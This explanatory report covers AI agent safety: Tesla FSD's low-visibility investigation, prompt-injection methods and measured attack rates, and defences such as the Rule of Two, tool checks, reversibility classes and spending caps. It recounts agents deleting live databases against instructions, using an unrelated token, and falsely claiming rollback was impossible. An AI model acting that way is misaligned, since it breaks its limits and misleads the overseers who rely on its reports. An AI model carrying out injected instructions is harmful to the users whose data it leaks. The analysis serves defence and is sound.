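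NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. One of them, in November 2023, [killed a pedestrian]. On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more detailed inquiry that is often the last step before a recall (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured.

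NHTSA describes the alleged defect as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately, which is narrower than a lack of radar. In the crashes it reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The driver was supposed to be the backup, but a driver has no time to act on a warning that comes just before a collision.

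Tesla began work on an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. It also believed that limits in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting, and said it would examine six more recent incidents.

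Tesla also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that it had eliminated the glare problem with "direct photon-counting", a different way of using the camera signal. In a letter of 2 July 2026, NHTSA asked for the tests behind that claim. It also asked for the maximum distance at which the system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight, a breakdown that an average would hide.

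In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asks whether changes to reduce false braking in poor visibility led the system to miss more real hazards. Raising the threshold for an alarm can reduce false alarms, but it generally causes more misses unless detection also improves.

In the letter, NHTSA asks for everything connected with an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title alone does not establish what the document concludes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until 23 September to provide this material and complete seven other answers.

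The case was still an engineering analysis in October 2026, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD in November, and Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the release notes, in which Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather. The notes give no detection distances for fog or glare, so the regulator can't use them to answer its question.

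### Whether another sensor would help

Radar sends out radio waves and measures their reflections. Fog and dust affect these waves much less than they affect visible light, and sun glare doesn't affect them at all. Lidar measures distance with its own laser pulses, so it works in the dark. But fog and dust scatter laser light, so Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* overstates lidar's reliability when it argues that poor visibility has little effect on either sensor.

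The argument for mixing sensor types is that they are less likely to fail from the same cause. Fog can blind eight cameras at once while a radar beside them still detects the truck ahead. *Elon Musk'tan otonom sürüş itirafı*, a Turkish news report from Yeniçağ, says that Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, uses 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars. It also says that Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has acknowledged that small, dark animals are difficult to detect at night.

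Musk replies that an extra sensor can make the whole system worse. Jalopnik quotes him as saying that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio. He also argued that people drive with their eyes, so cameras and neural networks should be enough. *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026) attributes to him the further argument that the ambiguity created by conflicting sensors is more dangerous than reliance on one type. The article is labelled as AI-generated, so it is a weak source for his exact position, but the argument is still worth answering.

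Suppose the warehouse robot has a second detector that is as accurate as the original, and the two detectors' errors are independent. The owner must decide what happens when only one detector raises an alarm.

| Detectors and rule | Drives into an occupied aisle | Stops at an empty aisle | Expected cost per aisle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1 in 200 aisles | 5% of empty aisles | 5.9 |
| Two, stop if either sounds | 1 in 2,000 aisles | 9.75% of empty aisles | 1.9 |
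| Two, stop only if both sound | About 1 in 105 aisles | 0.25% of empty aisles | 9.9 |

Adding a second detector makes the robot more dangerous if it stops only when both detectors report a person. Stopping when either one does makes it much safer but nearly doubles the number of unnecessary stops. When the detectors disagree, the chance that someone is in the aisle is about 9%, well above the 1% threshold for stopping, so the robot should stop.

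Apart from the cost of buying and running it, a second detector would never leave an agent worse off if the agent weighed every reading correctly, because it could always ignore the extra readings. But the right weights are hard to find. Suppose a car's radar mistakes a bridge over the road for an obstacle, while its camera shows a clear lane. The car has to trust the camera here to avoid braking for the bridge, but in fog it needs the radar. Its software must therefore detect when visibility falls and give the radar more weight. NHTSA alleges that Tesla's software fails to detect reduced visibility.

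Teslas still had false alarms after the company stopped using radar. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an investigation of "phantom braking" in 2021 and 2022 Teslas, which slowed suddenly with nothing ahead of them. Reports covered about 25,900 vehicles, and many described sunny roads with shadows. NHTSA found no collisions and took no action, and reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. It noted that some behavior in Tesla's data aligned with the move from combined radar and vision to vision alone. This doesn't establish that the change caused the braking, since publicity also affected the number of complaints, but it is evidence that relying on a single type of sensor doesn't prevent such errors.

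The nine visibility crashes can't settle the dispute either, because nobody has published how similar cars with radar performed over the same distance in the same conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, its poor-visibility tests from before and after the 2021 change, and any comparisons between configurations.

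## Inputs that outsiders can change

An office agent takes many of its inputs from people who could write them to steer it, whereas nobody shapes the fog that blinds a car's cameras to steer the car. Anyone can send the manager an email or a meeting invitation, or publish a web page that her assistant may open, and can choose every word in it.

### How content becomes a command

An ordinary mail program displays a message without acting on the requests in it, but a language model may act on them because it has no firm boundary between content and instructions. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that the operator's instructions, the user's request and any content the agent fetches all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where a web page begins and ends, and train a model to give the user's words priority.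 But the markers are part of the same sequence, and only the model's training enforces the priority.

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to summarise her morning mail, and a message from a stranger includes an instruction to forward a client's file. If the assistant forwards the file, the stranger's prompt injection has succeeded. A prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads so that the agent takes it as an instruction. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the typed text to the database separately. Language models are harder to protect because people value them for following instructions in ordinary language, wherever those instructions appear.

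Chhabra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Security*, call the stranger's method indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker is the user. An attacker can also put the text in an image or in parts of a web page that the browser doesn't display, so a person viewing the page may see nothing wrong. In mid-2025, a flaw in Microsoft Copilot known as EchoLeak meant an email could trigger the release of sensitive data without any action by the user.

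An input can also mislead an agent without containing instructions, as a false news report might mislead a trading agent. A defence that looks only for instructions will miss such an input.

### Untrusted content, private data and a way out

A hijacked agent can use only the channels and actions it already has. Willison therefore warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can use an agent with all three to collect private data and send it out. Even a tool that only loads images can leak data, because the web address it requests can contain the stolen data. One tool may provide all three capabilities. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read public issue reports, which anyone can file, read private code and publish proposed changes.

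Willison's combination describes theft, but an attacker who wants to delete the manager's appointments doesn't need to send data anywhere. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers both cases with three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change the state of something or communicate externally.

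Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these properties in any one session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. A new session starts with none of the earlier text in the model's input. If a task needs all three in one session, the agent should not work without human supervision or another reliable check.

The office assistant has all three. It reads strangers' mail, has access to clients' records and can send information out through the browser. It can also send information out through the calendar, by putting it in the description of an event with an outside guest. The manager's approval step doesn't cover the browser or the calendar.

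The firm could remove A by restricting the assistant to approved websites and mail from colleagues and existing clients. But it would then miss enquiries from new clients, and a thief could still write from a client's hijacked account. Removing B would mean taking away the mailbox, which the assistant needs for most of its work. To remove C, the firm could let the assistant read and draft but require the manager's approval for everything that leaves the firm or changes a record. She might then face dozens of requests a day, including one for each web search, and begin to approve them without reading them. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly.

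Two separate sessions would preserve more of the assistant's usefulness. One could read mail and draft replies, with no browser and no ability to send, while the other could browse the web with no mailbox or saved logins. The assistant's memory, which the firm has switched on, would have to be off or separate for each session. Otherwise, the assistant could remember a client's bank details from the mail session and disclose them through the browser. Meta also describes a one-way switch within a session, in which an agent first uses the internet without private data, then loses the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

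An agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm, although a diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) labels every pair "Safe". If the assistant could only read mail and write summaries, a thief's email could still induce it to report that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the manager herself might then pay the thief. Meta counts misinformation in an agent's response among the less serious outcomes of injection, but this error could cost an accountancy firm a great deal. Meta also says that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent with only B and C could delete the wrong client's records without any attacker being involved.

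### Results from 2025 and 2026

Agents in 2025 were easy to mislead. In 254 of the 492 tasks in RiOSWorld, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the risk comes from the environment. The agent may meet a phishing site or email, a pop-up, a forged login page, misleading text on the screen, or a test meant to block automated programs. Many of these appear partway through the task. Fixed rules check whether the agent completed the risky action, such as clicking a phishing link. A language model judges from the agent's reasoning and actions whether the agent intended to complete it.

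The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the agents intended the risky action in 89% of the environmental tasks and completed it in 60%. They completed it in 89% of tasks with misleading text, but only 21% of those with forged login pages. Some failures were misclicks rather than obedience to a command, as agents often tried to close a pop-up, missed the "X" and clicked the advertisement.

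These rates don't estimate the danger of ordinary use, because Yang and colleagues favoured tasks that often triggered the risk and simplified the conditions for some of them. The gap between intention and completion is still worrying. Some agents failed to cause harm because they lacked the skill, so a more skilful agent with the same judgement would have caused more harm.

Newer models are much harder to hijack. In July 2026, Anthropic published attack results in the system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 5. The table gives results for models using extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before acting. "Probes" inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. "Auto mode" combines probes with a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

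| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Added safeguards | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 200 | None | 7.14% | 7 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | Computer use | 200 | Probes | 5.11% | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | 200 | Probes | 0.25% | 1 of 14 |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 10 | None | 31.5% | 81 of 129 |
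| Opus 4.8 | Browser | 10 | Auto mode | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 10 | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | Browser | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |

For comparison, VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Opus 4.6. In computer use, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

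The computer-use attacker was an automated tool that practised on the same 14 scenarios. Anthropic calls its test conditions deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know the details of a deployment and could be detected each time they try. But an attacker can buy a widely sold assistant and rehearse on it in private.

The browser test found no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, which is consistent with anything from complete protection to failure in about 2.3% of similar scenarios. Even at that failure rate, a test of this size would show no successful attacks about one time in 20. Results for one model also don't carry over to others from the same company. Without safeguards, attacks in the browser test succeeded 0.93% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 29.7% of the time against Claude Mythos 5, so a firm that changes models needs new figures.

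Anthropic also ran a benchmark it had developed with the security firm Gray Swan, the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies, and other model developers. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that had worked against several models. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included safeguards. This difference should favour its competitors, but Anthropic chose the attacks and reported the scores.

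Developers don't publish enough about prompt injection for a buyer to compare their models. According to a mid-2026 comparison by VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks through connected services, and Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

Outside tests are less reassuring than Anthropic's figures, though they don't directly contradict them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) describes a University of Washington study of seven browsers with built-in agents. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but in four of the seven, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from another site. The researchers ran the tests in January and February, before Opus 5 existed. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models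 from every provider in realistic office tasks, but PromptArmor sells AI security and has an interest in the result.

Test conditions can also distort the rates. In *Mirror Dimension for Agents*, Google explains that a model may act differently if it suspects it is being tested. Google's Chrome team therefore built a synthetic copy of the web in which agents see ordinary web addresses.

### Repeated attempts

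An attacker who fails can usually send another email. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. For a success rate *p* and *n* attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To keep this chance below 1% over 100 attempts, the success rate of each attempt would have to be about 0.01%.

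Real attempts are not independent, because an attack that fails once often fails again for the same reason. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against that older model of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% for ten and 99% for 100.

The Opus 5 computer-use results show where the difference comes from. A rate of 0.54% over 2,800 attempts means about 15 successes. All of them occurred in one of the 14 scenarios, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If the successes had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. An attacker in the vulnerable scenario would probably succeed within ten attempts, while all 200 attempts failed in each of the other 13. The average rate doesn't show this, so an assessor should also ask how many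 scenarios had a success and what those scenarios had in common.

Dependence between attempts matters less when one attack reaches many agents and the attacker doesn't need to hijack any particular one. If 10,000 agents each read the same web page once and the injection on it works 0.2% of the time, the expected number of hijacked agents is 20, even if the successes are correlated.

### Training and filtering

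Training a model to resist injection leaves all its tools in place, and the fall in attack rates from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 shows how much a new model can improve. But more training examples don't always help. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool found 7,132 working attacks and another found 4,282. The researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each collection. In the worst result for each copy, new attacks hijacked the one trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 difficult tasks and the other in 11. The larger collection may have contained mostly rewordings of a few tricks. The test was small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four comparisons.

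Training can also make an agent give up whenever its data looks suspicious. The same researchers tried to avoid this by training agents to check whether each action served the user's request. One model trained this way completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before the training. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

A filter can inspect content before the model acts on it, but a false alarm may remove information the user needs. Under one attack in the same research, an agent behind a filter called PromptGuard finished only 16% of its users' tasks because the filter discarded whole emails and documents. Anthropic's injection results for auto mode don't include the number of legitimate actions it blocked, so they don't show how much it reduces the agent's usefulness.

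Willison objects that even a filter that catches 95% of attacks is inadequate for security. If each attack has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 14 attacks gets through is better than even. Anthropic uses two layers, one for incoming content and one for outgoing actions, so that an attack has to defeat both. The benefit depends on how often both layers fail on the same attack. For example, a request that looks like a normal message from a client might pass the first layer and lead to an action that also looks normal and passes the second.

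In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) thinks that prompt injection cannot be prevented in general, but that defenders are getting much better at blocking specific cases. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is more hopeful about browsers, though it cites OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. The measurements support Schneier's narrower claim.

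### Marking sources and separating reading from acting

Another approach keeps track of where content came from. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions two Microsoft techniques: spotlighting, which isolates untrusted inputs for the model, and FIDES. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) explains that FIDES tracks how confidential and how trustworthy each piece of information is as it moves through the system.

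If a label only tells the model that a passage is untrusted, the model may still obey the passage. Software outside the model can use the label to enforce a firmer rule, such as refusing to send any message that draws on a stranger's email. But once the assistant has read one such email, the software may have to treat everything the assistant writes afterwards as untrusted, and the assistant can then do little without approval.

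A system can also set its steps before it reads anything from outside. Hong and colleagues cite CaMeL, which separates control flow from data flow. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to find the date a client proposed by email and add the meeting to her calendar. The system sets the steps from her request alone: open the email, extract a date, create an event. A separate model with no tools then reads the email and returns only the date. Text injected into the email could still supply a false date, but it could not add a step, such as forwarding a file.

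This design is less useful when the right steps depend on what the message contains. If the manager says "deal with whatever this client needs", the system cannot set the plan before reading the email. A false value can also do harm even when the plan is fixed, especially if it is the account number for a payment.

### Removing an action

The most reliable defence against a particular harm is to make the action that causes it impossible. According to Willison, after researchers reported data theft through assistants, vendors usually fixed the problem by blocking the route the data took out. The model might still follow the attacker's instruction, but it could no longer send the data by that route. Willison objects that the possible routes are almost limitless, and that a vendor cannot block those a user opens by adding tools from elsewhere.

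A narrower version of this defence blocks an action only under stated conditions. Hong and colleagues describe an airline agent that could cancel a flight the passenger had already taken, because the rule against doing so appeared only in the agent's prompt. A few lines of code in the booking tool could check the flight's status and refuse the cancellation. Across three benchmarks, they found that software could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. On one benchmark, a better model also reduced violations, from 52% of runs with GPT-4o to 20% with GPT-5, but could not rule them out.

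Hong and colleagues report that these checks didn't reduce the number of tasks the agents completed, and often increased it. They suggest that a refusal gives the agent clear feedback, so it can try a permitted alternative. However, their agents had narrow jobs and a fixed set of tools. In the accountancy firm, the mail tool could reject every recipient outside an approved list, regardless of any injected text. The browser would still need a list of approved sites, because a check on content would have to recognise a client's private information in any form the assistant might type.

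## Choosing how the agent can act

A mail tool that rejects unapproved recipients removes the dangerous part of an action and keeps the useful part. A designer can make similar choices for every action interface, including how general the tool is and how easily its actions can be undone, if at all. The designer can also limit the size and rate of actions, have a person approve them beforehand or review them afterwards, and let the agent see what each one did. More deployments now depend on these choices, since action tools make up most of the usage that Stein measured.

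### Narrow and general tools

A general tool lets the agent write its own commands, while a narrow tool performs one operation and lets the agent fill in only a few details. Hong and colleagues compared the two using GPT-5 on 300 medical-records tasks. In the first version, the agent wrote its own web requests to the records system. In the second, it had eight tools that each made one kind of request. In the third, it had the same eight tools, but software checked every request against 23 safety rules before carrying it out. The agent's prompt contained these rules in all three versions.

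| Tools | Runs that broke a rule | Runs the researchers could not classify | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General web requests | 39% | 9.7% | 64% |
| Eight narrow tools | 23% | 0.3% | 59% |
| Eight narrow tools with checks | 0% | 0% | 67% |

Narrow tools reduced the violations, but almost a quarter of runs still had them. A tool that only orders medication will still accept an order for the wrong patient unless something checks the patient. The last row is zero by design, because the software rejects every request that breaks one of the 23 rules. The zero doesn't cover rules that the researchers lacked the medical knowledge to write, such as the right dosage units for each drug.

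The small drop in completed tasks with narrow tools could be due to chance. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may break fewer rules. But when simulated users tried to talk the agent into breaking a rule, it broke one in 62% of runs even with the narrow tools, so a designer has good reason to add the checks.

### Twelve classes of action

An agent with a narrow tool can still do something that nobody can undo. Hsu and colleagues therefore organise the actions in their Agent Reliability Profile around reversibility, meaning whether, how fast and at what cost someone can undo them. Their twelve classes run from actions with no side effects to actions that extend the agent's reach.

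| Class | Action | Example | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Read or retrieve | Search a policy | Not applicable |
| A2 | Analyse or compute | Run a simulation | Not applicable |
| A3 | Draft for a person | Write a memo | Full |
| A4 | Recommend or route | Escalate a case | Full |
| A5 | Write to internal records | Add a case note | Reversible |
| A6 | Commit an internal change | Merge code | Partial |
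| A7 | Communicate externally | Notify a customer | Hard to reverse |
| A8 | Make a bounded transaction | Block a card | Partial |
| A9 | Move funds | Release a wire transfer | None |
| A10 | File with a regulator | Report suspicious activity | None, with legal effect |
| A11 | Change access or infrastructure | Alter permissions | None, and it amplifies other risks |
| A12 | Delegate | Create another agent | Amplifies other risks |

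These ratings describe typical actions, so an assessor still has to find out what the installed system allows. For example, class A8 includes a trade that the bank can cancel only until the cancellation window closes. Undoing an action may also leave some of the harm in place. A bank can unblock a card in seconds, but the cardholder may already have missed a train. Other actions, such as injecting insulin, cannot be reversed.

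A11 and A12 need particular care because they can undo restrictions on the rest of the list. For example, an agent that may not move funds but may alter permissions can give itself the right to move funds, so the prohibition is only as strong as whatever prevents that change in permissions.

### Five tiers of autonomy

The risk of an action also depends on what a person does before it takes effect. Hsu and colleagues define five tiers for the autonomy part of a deployment's scope.

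| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over when it cannot continue |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, while a person does the task | Not applicable |
| T1 | Assists with single actions, each of which a person starts | The person, at every step |
| T2 | Carries out several steps, while a person approves every material action and sees what it will affect | The person, continuously |
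| T3 | Handles the whole task and asks for help when uncertain or at defined triggers | The person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Works within strict bounds with no approval at the time | The system, which enters a tested safe state and notifies a person afterwards |

A deployment is "unprofiled", or U, if nobody has specified its bounds or its fallback. Hsu and colleagues treat this as a finding that the firm must fix, suspend or formally accept.

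The accountancy firm's assistant doesn't meet the definition of T2. The office manager approves every chat message, but the assistant can also fill in a web form or move a client meeting without her approval. The firm must either extend the approval step to those actions or remove them.

A higher tier isn't always riskier. Hsu and colleagues note that a T4 deployment with a well-tested safe state may be safer than a T3 deployment whose human backup is unreliable. A safe state is the condition the agent should bring about when it can no longer continue safely. Their T4 example is a system that approves or declines card payments within milliseconds. Nobody could review a decision that quickly, so the system's safety has to come from preset rules that limit it.

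### Is reading safer than drafting a payment?

Hsu and colleagues argue that, judged by action class alone, an agent that only reads but works without supervision carries less risk than an assistant that drafts wire transfers for one-click approval. They reason that a mistaken reading changes nothing, whereas a mistaken transfer sends money that may never be recovered.

Their own table complicates this comparison. Drafting is in class A3, which they rate as fully reversible, and the person's click moves the funds. The assistant is the riskier of the two only if that click is a weak check. That depends on the approver, which is covered by the autonomy tier, so the comparison can't rest on the action classes alone.

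An objection from the other direction is that reading can leak data. The table lists the reversibility of reading as "not applicable", and a footnote explains that this leaves out leaks and theft through security weaknesses. But a disclosure is nearly impossible to reverse, because nobody can make a stranger forget a client's tax return. Hsu and colleagues partly allow for this with a separate entry for data sensitivity, which they say can materially raise the risk of a read-only agent.

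An invented example shows how easily the order can change. An assistant drafts 200 transfers a month of 5,000 euros each. It enters the wrong account in 1% of them, and the approver catches 80% of those errors. An average of 0.4 wrong transfers go out each month, for an expected loss of 2,000 euros. A read-only agent can read the files of 10,000 clients, and a leak of all of them would cost the firm 300 euros per client, or 3 million euros. If the chance of such a leak is one in 1,000 each month, the expected monthly loss is 3,000 euros.

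If the same reader had access to only 500 clients, its expected loss would be 150 euros. The comparison is therefore sound for an agent that reads little of value, or one whose output goes only to people already allowed to see the data. But it is unsafe as a general rule, particularly for an agent that reads confidential files and can also search the web.

### Two deleted databases

Stein attributes several accidents, including the deletion of live databases, to agents that had tools for irreversible actions. Two well-known deletions support this, although both owners eventually recovered their data. People misjudged which actions they could reverse, as well as what the agent was able to do.

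The earlier case happened in July 2025 on Replit, a platform whose agent builds software from a user's descriptions. The user, Jason Lemkin's firm SaaStr, gives its account in *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*. The agent had direct access to live business data while developing the app, and SaaStr had not realised that the preview and development versions shared one database. The agent ran destructive commands after its queries came back empty. An empty result alone doesn't show whether the data is missing, the query is wrong or the program has connected to the wrong database.

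Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, and the instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent could still write to the database. After the deletion, the agent told him that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. It did work, according to a post by Lemkin reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. The AI Incident Database's *Replit* page reports that the agent's false claim delayed the recovery.

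Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode for the agent. Replit's *Development and production* now describes an agent that reads live data through a read-only copy. The copy may be slightly out of date, but that is a minor drawback given that the agent cannot delete live data through it.

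The later case is better documented because both the customer and the hosting company published accounts. PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses and kept its data with the hosting company Railway. According to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, an agent in the code editor Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database on 24 April 2026.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When it found a credential that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It did this with an access token taken from an unrelated file, and the deletion took nine seconds. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data.

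When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's later explanation of an action is weak evidence of what caused it. But the missing check is important, because the agent might have been able to look up whether the live system used the volume. Crane also says the agent was under written instructions not to run destructive commands unless the user asked.

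Crane says that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, replies that narrower tokens existed, but admits that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Either way, the token could delete everything in the account, and PocketOS had stored it where a general-purpose agent could find it.

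The volume's backups were stored on the same volume, so they appeared to have been deleted too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and on Saturday morning customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane still didn't know whether Railway could recover the rest. Railway later recovered all of it, and Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate offsite backups for disasters.

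Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but those who used the programming interface could not undo it because it took effect immediately. A Railway employee explained this difference in *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume that another customer had lost on 13 April. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to both routes and to the backups. An assessor should therefore test how to undo an action through the interface that the agent will use, since the one that people use may behave differently.

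Abdelwahab also recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which offers a fixed set of tools and keeps no tokens on disk. His claim that with these tools "it's not possible for an agent to go rogue" is too strong, because an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use. An agent that also has a command line and can find an old token can bypass the server, as the PocketOS agent bypassed the dashboard.

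### Whether the agent can see what it did

An agent that gets a misleading response to an action may repeat it or try something more drastic. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, Railway user alfer-svg reported that a delete command had twice returned "true" without deleting the volume. Nobody has confirmed the report, but it describes a common weakness. The response showed only that the service had accepted the command, so the user had to list the volumes to find out whether it had worked.

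A missing reply is harder to interpret. If a payment agent sends 500 euros to a supplier and the connection drops before the bank replies, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through. It may pay the supplier twice if it tries again, or leave the supplier unpaid if it gives up. In trading, this kind of missing feedback can cost a firm large sums of money.

Engineers usually prevent duplicate payments by giving each payment a unique reference. The bank carries out only one payment per reference, so the agent can safely send the same request again. The software around the model should assign the references, because the protection fails if the agent creates a new one for every retry. The agent should also confirm the result through a separate channel, such as the account statement, and stop after a fixed number of attempts.

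### Exposure

Better feedback shortens the time before someone notices a fault. An agent's exposure is the most harm it can do before someone or something stops it. For repeated actions:

exposure = rate × size × time needed to detect and stop

If an agent can make 20 payments a minute of up to 500 euros each, and the firm needs eight minutes to detect a fault and stop the agent, the exposure is 20 × 500 × 8 = 80,000 euros. The calculation must use the largest payment the bank will accept from the agent, rather than the largest the agent normally makes. If the bank would accept payments of 50,000 euros, the exposure is 8 million euros.

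The eight minutes might be five for an alert to sound, two for an employee to open it and understand the problem, and one to revoke the credential. Hsu and colleagues recommend measuring several of these intervals in tests of T3 agents, including the time until a person acknowledges a request for help and the time until that person has competent control. An estimate of the response time that leaves out nights and weekends will be far too low.

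With a spending cap, the result depends less on those estimates. Suppose the bank refuses any payment that would bring the agent's total above 10,000 euros in any 60 minutes. A faulty agent would reach the cap after 20 payments, in about one minute, and could then pay nothing more for most of an hour. The table also shows what happens if nobody notices the fault for eight hours.

| Limits | Most it can pay in 8 minutes | Most it can pay in 8 hours |
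|---|---|---|
| 500 euros per payment, 20 payments a minute | 80,000 euros | 4,800,000 euros |
| The same, with a cap of 10,000 euros an hour | 10,000 euros | 80,000 euros |
| The same, with a further cap of 20,000 euros a day | 10,000 euros | 20,000 euros |

The hourly cap limits the loss in each hour whatever the model does, but the total over a whole night can still reach 80,000 euros. If the cap resets on the hour, a faulty agent can spend 10,000 euros at 10:59 and another 10,000 at 11:00. If it applies to each session separately, the total across five sessions can be five times as high. The agent's credential must also not allow it to raise the cap.

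A cap causes little disruption when ordinary work stays well below it. This one would barely affect a firm that makes 15 such payments an hour, but a firm that makes 200 would have to raise it or split the work between accounts. A fault can also use up the allowance and delay wages or other urgent payments, so the firm needs a way for a person to make those payments without the agent.

Rate limits do little when one action can do all the damage. The PocketOS agent needed only a single command, and nobody could have intervened within nine seconds. In such cases, the designer has to limit the size of the action or delay its effect. A 48-hour delay removes most of the risk if someone notices in time. But a volume deleted on Friday afternoon, as PocketOS's was, would be gone by Sunday afternoon, before staff at a firm that closes at weekends had returned to work.

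### Limits outside the model

A cap works because the bank enforces it without involving the agent. Aircraft designers use the same arrangement to prevent a stall, in which a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. On many modern airliners, a computer relays the pilot's commands to the surfaces that steer the aircraft. If the pilot pulls back too far, the computer limits the movement of those surfaces to keep the wing below the dangerous angle.

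The limit would work the same way if a learned controller were flying. To show that the aircraft stays out of a stall, engineers would need to analyse the limiter, its sensors and the aircraft's response. They would not have to predict every command the controller might send, which nobody can do for a large neural network.

In software, refusing a command is often sufficient. If a bank rejects a payment, the money stays where it was. But an aircraft keeps moving whatever the computer does, so the limiter must always have a safe command to substitute for a dangerous one. It must also intervene early enough for that command to work, and preferably gradually, since a sudden correction can cause new problems.

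A limiter depends on its own inputs. If the sensor that measures the wing's angle gives a false reading, the limiter may push the nose down when nothing is wrong. It also protects only against the hazard it measures, so a limiter that prevents stalls does not stop the aircraft from flying into a hill. The payment cap has a similar gap, because it checks the amount but not the recipient. A list of approved payees would close part of that gap, and the firm could enforce it in the same place as the cap.

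Hsu and colleagues list several more limits of this kind, such as making credentials expire, requiring two people to authorise an action, and leaving out a dangerous tool. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to ask whether the task needs a tool at all before restricting the tool.

### When approval works

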